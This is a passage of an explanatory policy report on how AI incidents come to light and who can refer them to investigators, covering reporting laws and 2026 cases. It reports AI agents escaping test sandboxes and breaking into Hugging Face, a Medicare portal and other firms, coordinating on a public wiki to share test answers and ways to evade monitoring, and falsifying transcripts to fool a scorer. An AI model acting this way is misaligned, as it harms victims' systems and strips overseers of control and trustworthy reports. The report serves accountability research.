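# Who can refer an AI incident to investigators when the developer or a powerful state stays silent

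## What is a referral, and where can silence stop one?

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an artificial intelligence system leads to harm, such as an injury, the disruption of a power grid, a violation of someone's rights, or damage to property or the environment. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. An investigation into either usually begins when the company that built the system reports what happened or a government asks for an investigation. If both stay silent, someone else has to start it: an employee, a victim, the government of another country, or a safety body that acts without waiting for a request. Whether any of them can do so depends on their legal rights and on the legal powers of the body they turn to.

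The definition above follows the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, and counts only harm that has already happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that they differ on this point. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue open to submissions from anyone, includes "near harm" events. The European Union and California define narrower terms for the events that companies must report, and neither defines the general word "incident".

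The choice matters because near misses can be far more common than harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Nobody knows whether AI incidents follow the same pattern. If they do, a system limited to harmful events would miss most of the warnings.

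US federal guidance uses a different test, based on what the AI system did. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two other federal agencies, defines a "control incident" as an event in which an AI agent (a system that acts by itself) takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a control near-miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them, the guidance treats the action as instructed, so the event is not primarily a control incident, however much damage it does.

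### Reports, referrals, investigations and enforcement

A report is a notice that an incident happened. At a May 2026 workshop, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, described incident reporting as formally notifying a designated government authority. Its slides, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish this from information sharing, the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. An authority that receives a report may have no obligation to the sender beyond confirming receipt.

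A referral is a request, from someone entitled to make it, that a particular body investigate a particular incident. An own-initiative investigation is one that a body opens without a referral, perhaps because of a news report. An enforcement action is an attempt by a regulator or prosecutor to impose a penalty or binding order on someone who broke a rule. Investigation and enforcement often go together, but either can happen alone. For example, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes but has no regulatory authority over airlines, and a regulator can fine a company for filing a late report without finding out why the system failed.

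An episode from 2026 shows the difference between a report and a referral. A model that the developer Anthropic was testing could not load a practice copy of a US government form, so it found the real one on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there. None went through, and Anthropic itself told the government (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A White House task force then declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Such a rule, if it works, produces more reports from developers, but it does not give a victim or a foreign government the right to have an incident investigated.

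### The chain from event to lesson

Seven steps lie between an incident and any lesson from it. The table shows which party controls each step where no law or agreement provides otherwise.

| Step | What happens | Who controls it by default |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices that an AI system did, or nearly did, harm | The developer, or the business using the system |
| Report | A notice reaches an outside body | The developer |
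| Referral | Someone entitled to do so asks a body to investigate | Whoever the law names, often only a government |
| Decision to open | The body decides whether it can and will investigate | The body, within the limits of its legal trigger |
| Access to evidence | Investigators obtain logs, models and testimony | The developer |
| Findings | Someone establishes what happened and why | Whoever investigated, often the developer itself |
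| Publication | Others learn of the findings | Whoever commissioned the investigation |

The trigger in the fourth row is the act or event that legally allows or obliges a body to begin investigating. Some bodies need a referral, while for others the event itself is enough, such as a crash for an air accident investigator.

Developers dominate the early steps because they hold the data. Sidhu and colleagues found that laws and technical standards typically give the main responsibility for monitoring to the organisations that develop, provide or deploy AI systems. But these organisations' automated monitors have gaps. In one study of generative AI cloud services, humans rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure covers many kinds of service failure, so it does not measure how many harmful events monitors miss, but it does suggest that a developer's own monitoring is not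 enough on its own. The signs of an incident may also be scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and the makers of applications built on a model, so no single firm can see them all.

Evidence is harder to gather for AI incidents than for machinery failures. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at the May workshop raised one difficulty: an AI system may respond differently to the same conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. They therefore depend on the original logs, which the developer usually has. The NIST guidance does not change this, because it is voluntary and assigns the collection, retention and analysis of evidence to the organisation that trains or tests the agent.

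The same company may then write the findings. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that AI companies largely run their own investigations of such breaches, which critics see as a conflict of interest. Outsiders have sometimes taken part, including after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, who wrote that, as far as they knew, the only people to examine that incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that such voluntary inquiries have produced concrete lessons, but that their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

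An invented case shows where the chain can break. Suppose a developer is testing an agent that gets onto the internet, reaches a hospital's systems in another country and alters forty prescriptions. A pharmacist notices the odd doses and corrects them before any patient takes one. The developer's monitor flags the session, but an engineer takes it for a false alarm and closes the ticket. The hospital blames a software update. Here the chain breaks at detection, because each organisation knows only part of what happened and nobody yet has an incident to report or refer.

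Now suppose the hospital's technicians trace the changes back to the developer. The hospital asks its national safety authority to investigate, and the authority agrees and asks the developer for the agent's logs. The developer, whose offices and servers are all abroad, sends a two-page summary and declines to send more. This time detection, referral and the decision to open an investigation have all worked, but the authority lacks access to the evidence. A better hotline would not have helped it, just as a power to demand logs would not have helped in the earlier case, where the hospital did not know an AI agent was involved.

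### Kinds of silence

A developer may be silent because it does not know about an incident. Anthropic said it took 72 days to detect a false tip that one of its models had sent to Philadelphia police, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an article by an executive at a security company. Penalties for failing to report do little about this kind of silence except give firms a reason to look harder. Looking harder does uncover incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes how, after OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in the summer of 2026, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

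A developer may also know about an incident and delay reporting it. The TechRadar article gives two examples: OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents breached a government system there, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. Both delays are counted from at or near the breach itself, so they don't show how long each company was unaware of it and how long it spent deciding what to say. Outsiders can rarely tell. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery has the same weakness, since the company is the one that knows when it discovered the problem.

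A third possibility is that the developer discloses only a narrow version of the incident. The best evidence for this comes from older industries. Some US states once exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, and companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Wei and Heim report that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. Carmakers under federal investigation gave misleading and confusing answers to requests for information. They also denied that defects existed or were related to safety, and in one case the manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the fault at issue.

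Outright refusal is the easiest kind of silence to recognise, and it is legal where taking part is voluntary. Only 23 of some 800 US railway companies, for example, joined a confidential scheme for reporting close calls. Firms that expect a lawsuit can also keep fewer records, which leaves a later investigator with little to demand.

States have their own ways of keeping an incident from investigators. A government can exempt its own uses from the rules. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act, for example, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A state can also withhold consent, without which the International Court of Justice cannot hear a case against it. A permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. And a state can punish the investigator. The United States sanctioned one prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in 2020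 and that prosecutor's successor in 2025. None of these examples concerned an AI incident, but states could use the same tools in one.

Regulators can also cause a less visible silence by not asking for reports at all. Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes have reason to do this, because a long list of incidents can make them look bad.

### Standing and compulsory powers

Standing is a person's legal right to make a referral or complaint that the receiving body must consider. Compulsory powers are an investigating body's legal ability to demand documents, testimony or access, with penalties for those who refuse. Lawmakers can grant standing without compulsory powers, or the reverse.

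Individuals have standing to bring complaints to the UN Human Rights Committee against states that have accepted the procedure. The committee must consider complaints that meet its conditions, but it cannot compel a government to hand over a file. A US state attorney general can usually subpoena a company in a consumer protection case, but a member of the public has no right to make the office open one. Several attorneys general expressed interest in the Hugging Face break-in, but Arnold and Llerena argue that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate its technical facts.

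They base their proposal on the NTSB, which can issue subpoenas, while aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. They would have Congress create a similar body for AI, but its investigations would open "only upon clear triggers" and stay within the incident at hand. These limits protect developers from open-ended searches. They also make the wording of the triggers more important, because the new body could not use its powers on an incident that falls outside them, however many people asked for an inquiry.

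### Three types of reporting

Most proposals for AI concentrate on the second step of the chain. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides reporting to outside bodies into three types. Under mandatory reporting, the law requires organisations to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. Under voluntary reporting, individuals and groups are allowed and encouraged to report, often under published guidelines. Citizen reporting comes from the public, journalists and watchdog organisations.

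Each type of reporting misses some incidents. Mandatory rules cover only what their drafters foresaw. Voluntary schemes in healthcare produced few reports, which Dixon and Frase attribute to a lack of incentive. Citizen databases rely largely on press coverage and volunteers, so an incident that no journalist hears of may never enter them. Dixon and Frase therefore recommend using all three together.

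They also recommend a separate, independent agency to investigate significant incidents. In a later paper, CSET gave the practical reason that some important facts may not be discernible when someone files the report. Such an agency can use any type of report to decide where to look, but the right to file a report does not by itself give someone standing.

### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim studied nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation and pesticides, and identified seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ. The last column of the table below shows how each dimension applies when a developer stays silent.

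| Dimension | Options | What it settles when a developer is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning, or accountability for harm | Whether a report can lead to penalties |
| Actors submitting and receiving reports | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments | Whether anyone but the developer has a channel |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Whether a discriminatory decision counts, or a break-in |
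| Level of risk materialisation | Hazards, situations, near misses or harm events | Whether reporters must wait until someone is hurt |
| Enforcement of reporting | Voluntary or mandatory | Whether silence breaks the law |
| Anonymity of reporters | Open, confidential or anonymous | Whether an insider risks retaliation |
| Post-reporting actions | Information sharing, disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Whether anything follows |

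Here, a hazard is a flaw in the system, and a situation is when that flaw is exposed to the outside world. The last row lists audit and regulatory action as things a recipient may do. No dimension covers whether the person who reported can insist on them, because the framework is about how information flows rather than the right to an investigation.

Opening more channels brings in facts that the main reporter lacks. In a longer version of the study, Wei and Heim (2025) describe research on collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports in the federal database and added detail to another 7% that others had already submitted.

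The choice of policy goal constrains most of the other choices. A company will not volunteer its mistakes to an agency that may fine it for them, so a system built for learning tends to promise confidentiality and leave punishment out. Accountability requires names and penalties, and few systems manage to serve both goals. The usual model for a learning system is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected more than two million reports since 1975. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs it and removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The railway scheme that attracted so few companies was a copy of this system, also run by NASA. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part than the railways were, because the developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share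 technical data.

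## How do AI incidents come to light when the developer says nothing?

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic broke into or wrote to other people's computer systems while their developers were testing or training them. In most of these incidents, the public first heard about it from the victim, a newspaper, a group of researchers or a prime minister rather than from the developer. The numbers in brackets in the table below are days since the incident began.

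| Incident | Event | Who found it | When the developer knew | When those affected heard from the developer | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July (9) | 20 July (9) | 16 July, from Hugging Face (5); 21 July, from OpenAI (10) |
| OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI, in a later review | August | 10 September (84) | 24 September, from Australia's prime minister (98) |
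| Google's Gemini and three companies | May | Apparently Irregular, the firm running the test | Late July at the latest | No date given | 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report (110 to 140) |
| OpenAI agents and a German-language wiki | From 24 May | OpenAI, then outside researchers in late August | Weeks before publication, perhaps in June | No notice reported | 4 September, from the researchers and Reuters (103) |
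| Anthropic model and Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic | 28 September (72) | 7 October (81) | 9 October, from Anthropic and the police (83) |
| Anthropic model and government forms | No date given | Anthropic | No date given | By 9 October | 9 October, from Anthropic |

### Hugging Face: the victim noticed first

In the week of 13 July Hugging Face's monitoring software connected several odd signals and revealed that an intruder had spent the weekend moving through the company's internal systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described the intruder as an autonomous AI agent system that had taken credentials and reached some internal datasets. The company fixed the vulnerability, brought in forensic specialists and told the police, but it could not say whose model had carried out the attack.

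OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company discovered that the agents were its own after a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on its research servers on 19 July. Staff who investigated found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in a third party's online account. They told Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face's own investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same third-party account. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

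The credentials would probably have led OpenAI to Hugging Face even without the public notice. But OpenAI started looking only because of the activity on 19 July, which came from later test runs and had played no part in the break-in. If those runs had gone normally, Hugging Face might have waited much longer to learn who attacked it.

OpenAI had also seen earlier signs of trouble. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led responders to the same cybersecurity evaluation that later produced the attack, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of a server. They took the server offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew of, and testing resumed on 7 July. Agents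 reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI conceded in its report that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

This history makes "the date of discovery" hard to pin down. The Hugging Face intrusion began on 11 July, but OpenAI knew weeks earlier that agents in its tests were getting around its controls. Those earlier events would probably count as control incidents under the federal guidance. The period for reporting them could therefore have started in May or June, while the period for reporting harm to an outside company would have started on 20 July.

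### What developers found in their own records

Anthropic was among the developers that searched their own records after the Hugging Face attack. It reread the transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. It published these findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and encouraged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews.

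OpenAI's own review uncovered the Medicare incident. On 18 June, an agent in an internal evaluation visited a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while looking for figures on public spending on medicines. The portal blocked some of its requests, and the agent got around the block. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached non-public files. OpenAI says that these files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its review found no sign that the agent had opened patient records.

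OpenAI told the Australian government that it had spotted the activity in August and had then spent time "validating and investigating the facts" before giving notice, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It notified the government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days after the discovery. For the rest of the 84-day delay, OpenAI apparently did not know about the activity. It gave notice by emailing a mailbox for disclosures from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the way OpenAI notified the government unacceptable and set up a taskforce to review the incident.

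The Australian public heard nothing for another two weeks after that email. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and texts that show delays and worries within the government. So a government that complains about a developer's silence may also delay telling the public.

The false police tip came from a test in which Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form, suggesting that it might have information about a case. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) cites a police statement that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, stopped the test and told the police on 7 October. The police already had the tip in the website's records, but it had been marked as spam and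 had never reached investigators.

Anthropic published its account on 9 October. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the company also disclosed that a model had submitted forms, apparently the State Department visa applications described earlier, to an unnamed government website. Anthropic said it had briefed the White House on the cases involving US government agencies and notified each agency.

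A search of old logs may be the only way to find an incident like the false tip, which looked like ordinary spam to its recipients. But the developer decides which logs to search and when to start. OpenAI and Anthropic began their reviews only after Hugging Face found an intruder.

### Google: a contractor knew, and a newspaper published

In May the security firm Irregular tested a Gemini model's hacking skills on simulated companies. The model was not supposed to have internet access, but its agents got online and entered the systems of three real companies. Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*, which draws on a Reuters report, quotes a Google vice-president as saying that the model stopped in all three cases. Google says it stopped once it recognised that the companies were real.

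Irregular said it told all the relevant AI laboratories in late July and contacted the affected companies during its investigation. Google said it had made sure the three companies knew, but gave no date. It also said it had notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. The incident became public when the Wall Street Journal published the story and Google confirmed it on Friday 18 September, at least seven weeks after Irregular told the laboratories. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Google had until then been one of the only AI laboratories with no disclosed security lapse.

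Google said it stayed quiet because its safety measures had worked, which treats the event as a near miss. But by the time the model stopped, it had access to all three companies, the kind of harm that security law usually covers. If a company may judge for itself whether an event was harmful, it can also control whether anyone hears about it.

Irregular also tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and had been involved in similar incidents that all three disclosed. Such a contractor can see a pattern across competing developers that none of them can see alone. But it depends on those developers for business, so it presumably has little reason to publish before they do.

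### The German wiki: evidence in plain sight

DseWiki is a German-language website for programmers that anyone can edit. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that it had about 20 edits in the decade before 24 May, when AI agents began posting there. They used the site as a message board to share answers to timed test questions and advice on avoiding restrictions and human monitoring.

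The site's human moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and started deleting them as spam. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, and began making backup copies of their pages when they noticed the deletions. Their activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

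Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have understood what the posts were until late August, when researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, looked for traces of unauthorised agents. The Hugging Face attack had prompted them to search on their own initiative. They published their findings on 4 September, and Reuters reported the same day that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier. In the Reuters story, carried by NDTV as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, people familiar with the matter said some OpenAI investigators had wanted a wider inquiry and met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

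OpenAI has not said when it found out. The researchers noticed that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses came to the wiki, and inferred that staff had seen the posts and shut the agents down. If staff did so on 22 June, the company stayed silent for 74 days.

On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had seen the event as "misalignment", meaning that the models had acted against their developer's intentions, and as similar to examples it had already published. It said it had traditionally reported misalignment in research publications, but had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident, so it contacted the victim and promptly disclosed the attack publicly. This may well be an honest account of how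 OpenAI sorted its incidents, but it does not rule out the motives that Reuters' sources described. The wiki's owners had an interest in knowing about the event whichever category OpenAI chose.

Direct questions had not revealed the incident either. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that two members of the US Congress wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask about similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when, so a regulator may have known before the public did.

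Within hours of publication, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that he and other volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a high-school chemistry class. Most of these finds consist of a handful of posts, and many lack independent confirmation. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers believed the newly found activity came from a different group of agents than the one that attacked Hugging Face. These agents had permission to use the web and had not needed to escape to reach it.

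### How many incidents stay hidden?

These incidents all came out eventually, so they are little help in estimating how many never do. One study of US securities filings traced 307 AI incidents at 21 listed companies and found that the companies had disclosed seven of them, or about 2%. Such a comparison can show how rarely companies tell investors about incidents already known from other sources, but it misses incidents that nobody has found and leaves out privately held developers.

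The 2% figure also does not show that companies broke the law in the other 98% of cases. US securities law concerns information that would matter to an investor, and a large company can reasonably decide that a chatbot's bad advice or one mistaken arrest would not affect its share price. The study is better evidence that securities filings are a poor place to look for AI incidents than that companies hide them.

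The cloud-service study mentioned earlier, in which people reported over a third of incidents, covers detection inside the company. Service failures tend to be noticed because customers complain when a service slows down or stops. But when an agent fills in a form on a stranger's website, its developer's customers would notice no disruption. Automated monitors might therefore catch a smaller share of such events than of service failures, though nobody has measured this.

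Public databases rely largely on press coverage and can also introduce errors of their own. The OECD runs an incident monitor with summaries written by AI. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the wiki incident to spring 2024. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), a second entry for the same incident, dates its start to May 2023. The incident began in May 2026. Anyone who used these entries to count incidents by year would count this one twice and get the year wrong both times. Both entries are dated 4 September, the day the story broke, so the monitor gave no earlier warning.

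### What outsiders can establish

A victim with good logs can work out much of what happened. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later technical account, which reconstructs about 17,600 of the attacker's actions. The company used AI to analyse its logs, and within hours it had a timeline, a list of the credentials the intruder had touched, and a way to separate real damage from decoys. The reconstruction also supported some conclusions about how the agents behaved, including that most of their actions failed. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent ran every destructive command it sent to the company's cloud systems as a simulation. He took this as a sign that the agent was exploring and not trying to break things.

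Few victims could do the same. Hugging Face needed both its AI specialists and its own computers. Safety filters on leading commercial models blocked its requests to analyze the attack records because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with freely downloadable weights, on its own machines. The Philadelphia police had only a single web form submission, which was marked as spam and contained nothing to show that an AI had written it.

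If agents act on a public website, people with no connection to the victim can investigate too. The Nightingale researchers recovered the wiki's deleted pages from its edit history and published their data so that others could check it. Willison turned the data into a searchable database within hours. The researchers count 3,700 different names that agents gave themselves on the site, but acknowledge gaps in their understanding of what the agents did, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. An action that an agent describes in a post may have failed or never taken place.

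Publicly available models helped in the search. The researchers asked Kimi K3, a Chinese model, what kinds of website an agent with restricted internet access might still be able to write to. Its suggestions included early wikis, which led the researchers towards the software that DseWiki uses. Kimi was useful because different models may produce similar ideas when given the same obstacle. That similarity also meant the test could not show whose agents had been on DseWiki.

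Testing a suspected developer's public models can also give a misleading result. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, is commercially available, but it ran with reduced safeguards in the evaluation. An outsider who tried to reproduce the attack with the public version might see it refuse and wrongly conclude that OpenAI's models were not responsible.

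### What only the developer can show

Hugging Face's logs recorded what the agents did on its systems, but not what OpenAI had asked them to do, what they wrote to one another inside OpenAI's network, or the text in which the models reasoned about their next step. Hugging Face therefore had to infer the motive, and it concluded that the agents wanted to steal the answers to a test. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, whom OpenAI allowed to read transcripts during a short and narrowly defined review, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers would help against the first motive, but not necessarily against the second.

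Internal records are not always reliable either. The same reviewers found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. The agents wrongly believed that the test's scorer would check how they had reached their answers. Written reasoning may also become less informative. Nolan reports that OpenAI evaluated its newer model, Astra, and found that the model's reasoning text reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour. An investigator who obtained every log might still not know why an agent acted as it did.

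Investigators might also want to run the model again under the same conditions. OpenAI locked away the weights of the research models after the attack, and on 25 July it stopped all use of the main one. That was a sensible way to contain the danger, but it means nobody can repeat the experiment without OpenAI's permission.

### Whose agent was it?

Outsiders can often show that an agent acted, but not who ran it. The researchers had several clues linking the wiki posts to OpenAI, but each had another possible explanation.

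| Clue | Why it pointed to OpenAI | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" | The agents may have known who was running them | Anyone can choose any name, and a model can be wrong about who made it |
| Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud | OpenAI sometimes uses Azure | So do a great many other customers |
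| The posts dealt with difficult technical questions against a time limit | AI developers use such questions to train and test models | Several developers run similar tests |
| Activity stopped after visits linked to OpenAI | Staff may have found the agents and shut them down | Staff may have been looking at someone else's agents, and the timing may be a coincidence |

Together the clues made a strong case, because an impostor would have had to produce all of them. But before publication OpenAI could say that it was unable to respond to a report it had not seen, and the company's own statement settled the question a day later. Most of the other websites that volunteers have found still have no such confirmation, so the volunteers cannot tell from the posts who was running the agents that wrote them.

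Even a victim with far better evidence may be unable to identify the source of an attack without the developer's help. Hugging Face found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation, but the name would also have appeared if an outside attacker had broken into OpenAI first and attacked Hugging Face from there. In its notice of 16 July, Hugging Face still thought the intruder might be using either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a freely downloadable one. Only OpenAI could supply the matching credentials that ruled out most of the alternatives.

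Identifying the model would not always identify the responsible company either. Irregular ran the tests in which Gemini entered three companies' systems, so a victim who traced the traffic might have reached Irregular or its cloud provider without finding the link to Google. If anyone can download the model, its developer may have no record of who was using it. A victim may therefore be able to prove that an AI agent broke in without knowing which company's logs an investigator should obtain.

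## Which incidents must a developer report?

A victim who cannot tell whose agent broke in may need the developer to come forward. The European Union and California already require developers to report some incidents, and New York and Illinois will follow at the start of 2027. All four define reportable incidents mainly by the resulting harm, so an agent can escape its developer's control and enter another company's systems without clearly triggering a duty to report, as happened at Hugging Face in July 2026.

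| Rule | What a developer reports | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National market surveillance authority | National fines, within limits in the Act |
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
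| EU Code of Practice | The same, with serious cybersecurity breaches named | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | The same | None of its own |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in urgent cases | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | In New York, an office in the Department of Financial Services | In New York, $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
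| US federal guidance | Control incidents and near-misses | None that binds | NIST and the National Security Agency (NSA) | None |

### The European duties

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- someone's death, or serious damage to their health
- disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
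- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that companies have complained that this causes confusion when they design reporting procedures.

Article 73 applies this definition to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run a power grid. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that providers of these systems must notify national market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules. A provider has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report any other serious incident.

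According to another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2025), the reporting period starts once the provider knows of a potentially serious incident and sees at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. That option matters because companies often want to be sure of the facts before they tell anyone. OpenAI later admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings about the Medicare incident sooner.

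Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Their providers must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

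The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay". Developers can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to the same periods as in Article 73, plus a five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

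### The state laws

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier" models, which it defines as general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
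- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit such behaviour do not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

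The legislature chose to leave out most near misses. *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a September 2025 analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes that lawmakers made to satisfy opponents. They restricted certain categories of incident to those that cause harm, and they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The penalty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report incidents but faces no fine under this law for failing to do so.

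Sidhu and colleagues report that an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied safety incidents to 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, before the state adopted California's definition. Illinois uses essentially the same definition, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), so a company that operates in all three states will have hardly any more incidents to report from 2027, though it will have less time to report them.

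### The federal guidance

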